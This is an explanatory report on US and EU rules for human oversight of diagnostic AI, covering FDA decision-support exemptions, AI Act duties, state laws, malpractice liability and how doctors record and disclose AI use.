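Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule that a doctor must approve every output of a diagnostic AI. In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can review the basis of its recommendations. European Union regulation does require human oversight.

### When American law exempts decision-support software

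In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software must meet all four conditions in the statute to qualify for this exemption. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing or a DNA sequence.
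2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It is intended to let her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers state whom the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show relevant details and point out missing data. In FDA's examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs by published results is exempt if it identifies the full study reports and the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments is a device because it identifies neither.

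Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. A program that raises an alarm for thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura in an emergency department would therefore be a device, however clear its explanation.

The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version thought it imposed limits that weren't in the statute.

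Hospitals can still use software that counts as a device. Its developer has to meet the FDA's device requirements, which may include clearance or approval before sale.

### A literature search and a general chatbot

FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that match a patient's information to peer-reviewed papers, provided they meet the fourth condition. A search program such as py-semtools fits this description well, because the doctor enters HPO terms and receives papers that she can open and read. Its developers would still have to tell her about the gaps in its index.

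DeepRare would probably also qualify for the exemption if a doctor entered only symptoms and test results, because the agency's examples of exempt software include a program that produces a differential diagnosis from such information. But if she added a file of the patient's DNA variants, the function that analyzes it would be a device. The agency treats a variant file as a pattern, even one filtered for variants associated with disease, so the tables used in the Boston study would also count as patterns. The exemption therefore excludes a feature that greatly improved DeepRare's results.

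Whether a general chatbot is a medical device depends largely on what its developer intends it for. If the company offers it for writing and everyday questions, it may not be one, and a doctor who pastes in a patient's history is using a tool that the FDA has never assessed for diagnosis. Toro-Tobon describes generative AI in primary care as often general-purpose and unregulated.

A company that promoted the same chatbot to doctors for diagnosis would have to meet all four conditions or comply with the device rules. The fourth would be difficult to meet, because an answer may come from training text that nobody can identify. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers can't use the exemption. FDA says such software meets the definition of a device, although under other policies it doesn't enforce the device rules for some low-risk products.

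The fourth condition concerns whether the software is meant to let a doctor review its answer, but the Lahore trial showed that a doctor who is able to review an answer may not review it well. The guidance partly addresses this problem, since the intended user must be able to understand the information and some developers may need to test whether users can. Such a test would be more convincing if it included planted errors.

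The FDA is still working out how to regulate generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that assesses risk by how independently the software acts and by how much harm an error could do, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency also asks whether tools are riskier when used by patients or generalists than by specialists, and it is considering competence tests modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials.

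Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the discussion paper creates no new requirements. Formal guidance is still to come. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve each result, so a hospital could let a system act within limits while a doctor supervises, if other laws allow it.

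The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

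These requirements resemble the Duke paper's conditions for effective review, except that Article 26 doesn't mention time. A hospital could reasonably read "support" to include it. The article also doesn't require hospitals to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

### Which date applies to medical AI

Most medical AI will have to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2028. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the EU's regulations on medical devices and on diagnostic tests.

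Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Most medical AI needs such an assessment. The table shows how the rules apply to four kinds of system.

| System | Why the AI Act applies | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that an outside body must assess | Medical-device law, through Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
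| Separate system for sorting emergency patients | Listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Simple device that the manufacturer may certify itself | Usually not high-risk | No high-risk duties |
| Chatbot that talks to patients | Transparency rules in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |

A system can fall into more than one row. For example, a chatbot that diagnoses patients could be subject to both the transparency and high-risk rules.

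Medical-device law already covers diagnostic AI, so it is regulated before 2028. European device law has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions generally needs an outside assessment, while a simple search of a library of papers is usually not a device. DeepRare could therefore be exempt in the United States when it receives only symptoms, but could count as a medical device and a high-risk AI system if a company sold it in Europe.

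Manufacturers will have to comply with both laws. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's association, had wanted medical devices to follow device law alone. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) partly concedes this by stating that the European Commission should be able to limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing points to a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework, so the duties could change again before 2028.

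The AI Act requires that patients be told about only some uses of AI. Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them. A hospital would have to tell a patient about an emergency triage system, but this article does not cover diagnostic software that is high-risk because medical device law covers it. Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that people are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency duties have applied since August 2026 despite the other delays. National laws on consent and data protection may still require a doctor to tell patients more.

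### What four state laws cover

American states have passed narrower rules about who must review AI and what patients must be told. The four laws below apply to different steps, and none covers the whole process from search to treatment.

| Law | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record | The practitioner reviews the records that AI creates and tells patients about its use |
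| California AB 3030, in force since January 2025 | Messages about a patient's health that a clinic or hospital produces with generative AI | A notice that AI wrote the message, and instructions for reaching a person |
| California SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Health insurers' decisions about whether care is medically necessary | A physician or other qualified professional makes any decision to deny, delay or change care on those grounds |
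| Illinois HB 1806, in force since August 2025 | Therapy and psychotherapy | A licensed professional provides the therapy and approves any treatment plan that AI drafts |

California's AB 3030 doesn't require a notice about AI if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. Suppose an AI system helps diagnose a patient's inherited kidney cancer and then drafts a letter explaining it, which her doctor reviews. This law wouldn't require the letter to mention AI. In Texas, her doctor would have to tell her about using AI for the diagnosis.

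The exemption encourages review, but a doctor who only glances at a letter can claim to have reviewed it. The patient then gets neither a careful review nor a notice that might have prompted her to ask questions.

The Illinois law allows AI to help a therapist with administrative work, such as scheduling, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client. It wouldn't stop a clinic from using a program to suggest a rare disease. SB 1120 wouldn't either, since it restricts insurers rather than the doctor who makes the diagnosis. Some states make exceptions for experiments, as Utah has done for prescription renewals.

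### International positions

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Medical Association (WMA) can influence national rules and professional standards, but their guidance doesn't bind hospitals. In its 2021 guidance on AI ethics, the WHO says that people should remain in control of medical decisions. The WMA, which represents national medical associations, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it wants AI to support doctors' judgement rather than replace it.

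The FDA's guidance describes when software is exempt from device regulation because a clinician can review its reasoning, and the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight without specifying approval of each output. Toro-Tobon goes further than either document, writing that the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. A hospital may have good reasons to require a doctor's approval, but that approval alone may not satisfy either set of rules.

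### Following, rejecting or never consulting the AI

Complying with these rules doesn't settle who must compensate a patient who is harmed. In a typical negligence case, the patient must show that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor would provide, and that this caused the harm. The details differ between countries and states, but the same test applies whether the doctor followed the AI, rejected it or never used it.

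A doctor who follows wrong advice can't usually defend herself by saying that it came from an AI. Suppose a system ranks atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome first, and the doctor waits for a genetic result without testing for thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura. If the patient dies of the second disease, a court would ask whether a competent doctor would have ordered the urgent blood test for it. Her defence would be stronger if a careful specialist could also have missed the error.

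A doctor who rejects an AI's advice that turns out to be right isn't automatically negligent. She may have had good reason to doubt that a baby had Dravet syndrome, for example because the seizures were short and began late. Her position is much weaker if she dismissed the suggestion without considering it and prescribed carbamazepine, which often makes seizures worse in that disease. The AI's warning would then be evidence that she could have known about the danger.

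It is harder to argue that a doctor was negligent for not consulting an AI system. Courts usually compare a doctor with others in her field, and few courts would currently expect every family doctor to run a rare-disease search. This could change if such searches become routine, especially for patients with obvious warning signs. A doctor whose hospital requires a search would already have to justify skipping it.

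Judging doctors against ordinary practice creates a problem for rare diseases. A doctor who follows the usual treatment is fairly safe legally, even if an AI system correctly suggested something unusual. If she follows an unusual suggestion and it is wrong, she has to justify departing from normal care. A cautious doctor may therefore ignore the AI in just the cases where the literature contains something she doesn't know. She can reduce her legal risk by ordering a safe test to confirm the suggestion before she changes the treatment.

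The patient must also show that a different decision would have helped, which can be difficult when a disease has no effective treatment. But a missed diagnosis can cause other harm. For example, parents may have a second affected child because nobody told them about the risk.

### Blaming a doctor for a system she can't control

A patient may be able to sue the hospital or the developer as well as the doctor. A hospital may be liable for its employee's mistake, or for choosing an unsuitable system and giving reviewers too little time. A developer may be liable if its product was defective. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will then be able to claim against the maker of a defective system without proving negligence.

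Critics object that in practice the doctor will take the blame. Toro-Tobon argues that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who have to care for patients while also detecting errors in systems they can't inspect. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups say the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. The groups also have an interest in the outcome, since their members would face fewer claims.

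The objection is strongest for errors that no reviewer could be expected to catch. In the earlier example of an AI that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a doctor who corrects 40% of its errors still leaves 60 wrong answers. The hospital chose this arrangement and could have learned its results from an audit. If most of its reviewers miss a certain kind of planted error, it is hard to call one doctor careless for missing a real one. But a hospital that knew this and changed nothing would bear much of the responsibility.

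In the trial by Liu and Wu, telling physicians that they bore full responsibility didn't make them more accurate. The result casts doubt on one possible justification for making doctors fully liable, which is that it would make them more careful. Liu and Wu argue that it also contradicts the old "captain of the ship" doctrine, which makes the doctor in charge answerable for everyone's errors. They warn that concentrating liability on doctors may make them practise defensively. However, their experiment is weak evidence about real lawsuits because no patient could sue the participants.

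Moving all the liability to developers would also be a problem, because a developer can't know that a doctor left out a symptom or failed to examine the patient. It seems fairer to divide responsibility by what each party controls. The developer would answer for the system's design, testing and stated limits, the hospital for choosing it and organising the review, and the doctor for the information she entered and the checks she could reasonably make.

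### What to record

Settling these questions fairly requires knowing what the AI proposed. Models change often, so the same query may get a different answer a month later. The doctor should therefore record what the AI proposed when she makes the decision, before she knows how it turned out.

In a hypothetical case, a neurologist sees an eight-month-old girl who has had two prolonged seizures with fever. The neurologist's note could be as short as this.

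| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Name of the search system, its version and underlying model, the date of the search, and the date of its newest papers |
| Information entered | Nine HPO terms and the age at each seizure; no name and no DNA data |
| The doctor's view beforehand | Febrile seizures most likely, Dravet syndrome possible |
| What the tool proposed | Dravet syndrome first, then another genetic epilepsy |
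| What was checked | Read two of the cited papers; asked the parents about the length of the seizures and any loss of skills |
| Who decided, and why | The neurologist ordered a genetic test because both seizures were prolonged and the first came at five months. She will avoid carbamazepine until the result arrives |
| What the parents were told | A program helped with the search, the diagnosis is unconfirmed, and the result should arrive in about four weeks |

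The software could fill in the first, second and fourth entries automatically. The neurologist has to write the others herself, and the reason for her decision matters most. A note containing only "AI output reviewed" doesn't help the next doctor or protect the one who wrote it. If she had rejected the suggestion, she would record which finding counted against it and what would make her reconsider.

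The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is too short for rare diseases. A laboratory may reclassify a variant years later, and some patients wait decades for a diagnosis. The hospital doesn't need to keep every technical log for that long, but it should keep the important entries in the patient's medical record. Reviewers could then find out whether an earlier search had suggested the right disease and, if so, why someone rejected it.

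### What to tell the patient

A doctor should tell the patient when AI contributed to a diagnosis or treatment, even where no law requires it. Patients who learn about it later may wonder what else the doctor left out. They can't learn from a general notice in the waiting room what the system did in their own case. Doctors have less reason to discuss software that only corrected the spelling in a letter.

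The explanation can be brief. The neurologist could tell the girl's parents that a program searched medical papers and suggested Dravet syndrome. She could add that she has read the main papers and thinks a test is worthwhile, but that most children with seizures during fever don't have this disease. She should also say what she still doesn't know and that she is responsible for the next decision. The parents may then remember something that the program never received, such as a cousin with epilepsy.

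If the doctor disagrees with a serious suggestion from the AI, she should usually tell the patient and explain why. Otherwise the patient may find the suggestion in the record and assume that nobody considered it. The doctor doesn't have to name every disease the AI lists, because mentioning several frightening but unlikely diagnoses could do more harm than good.

Telling patients about the AI doesn't make them responsible for its errors. Patients who agree to a search haven't consented to a careless review of its results, and they can't be expected to judge whether a model is reliable. The doctor should ask whether patients object to the tool, explain what she would do without it, and give them the name of the person to contact if new symptoms appear or the diagnosis later seems wrong.
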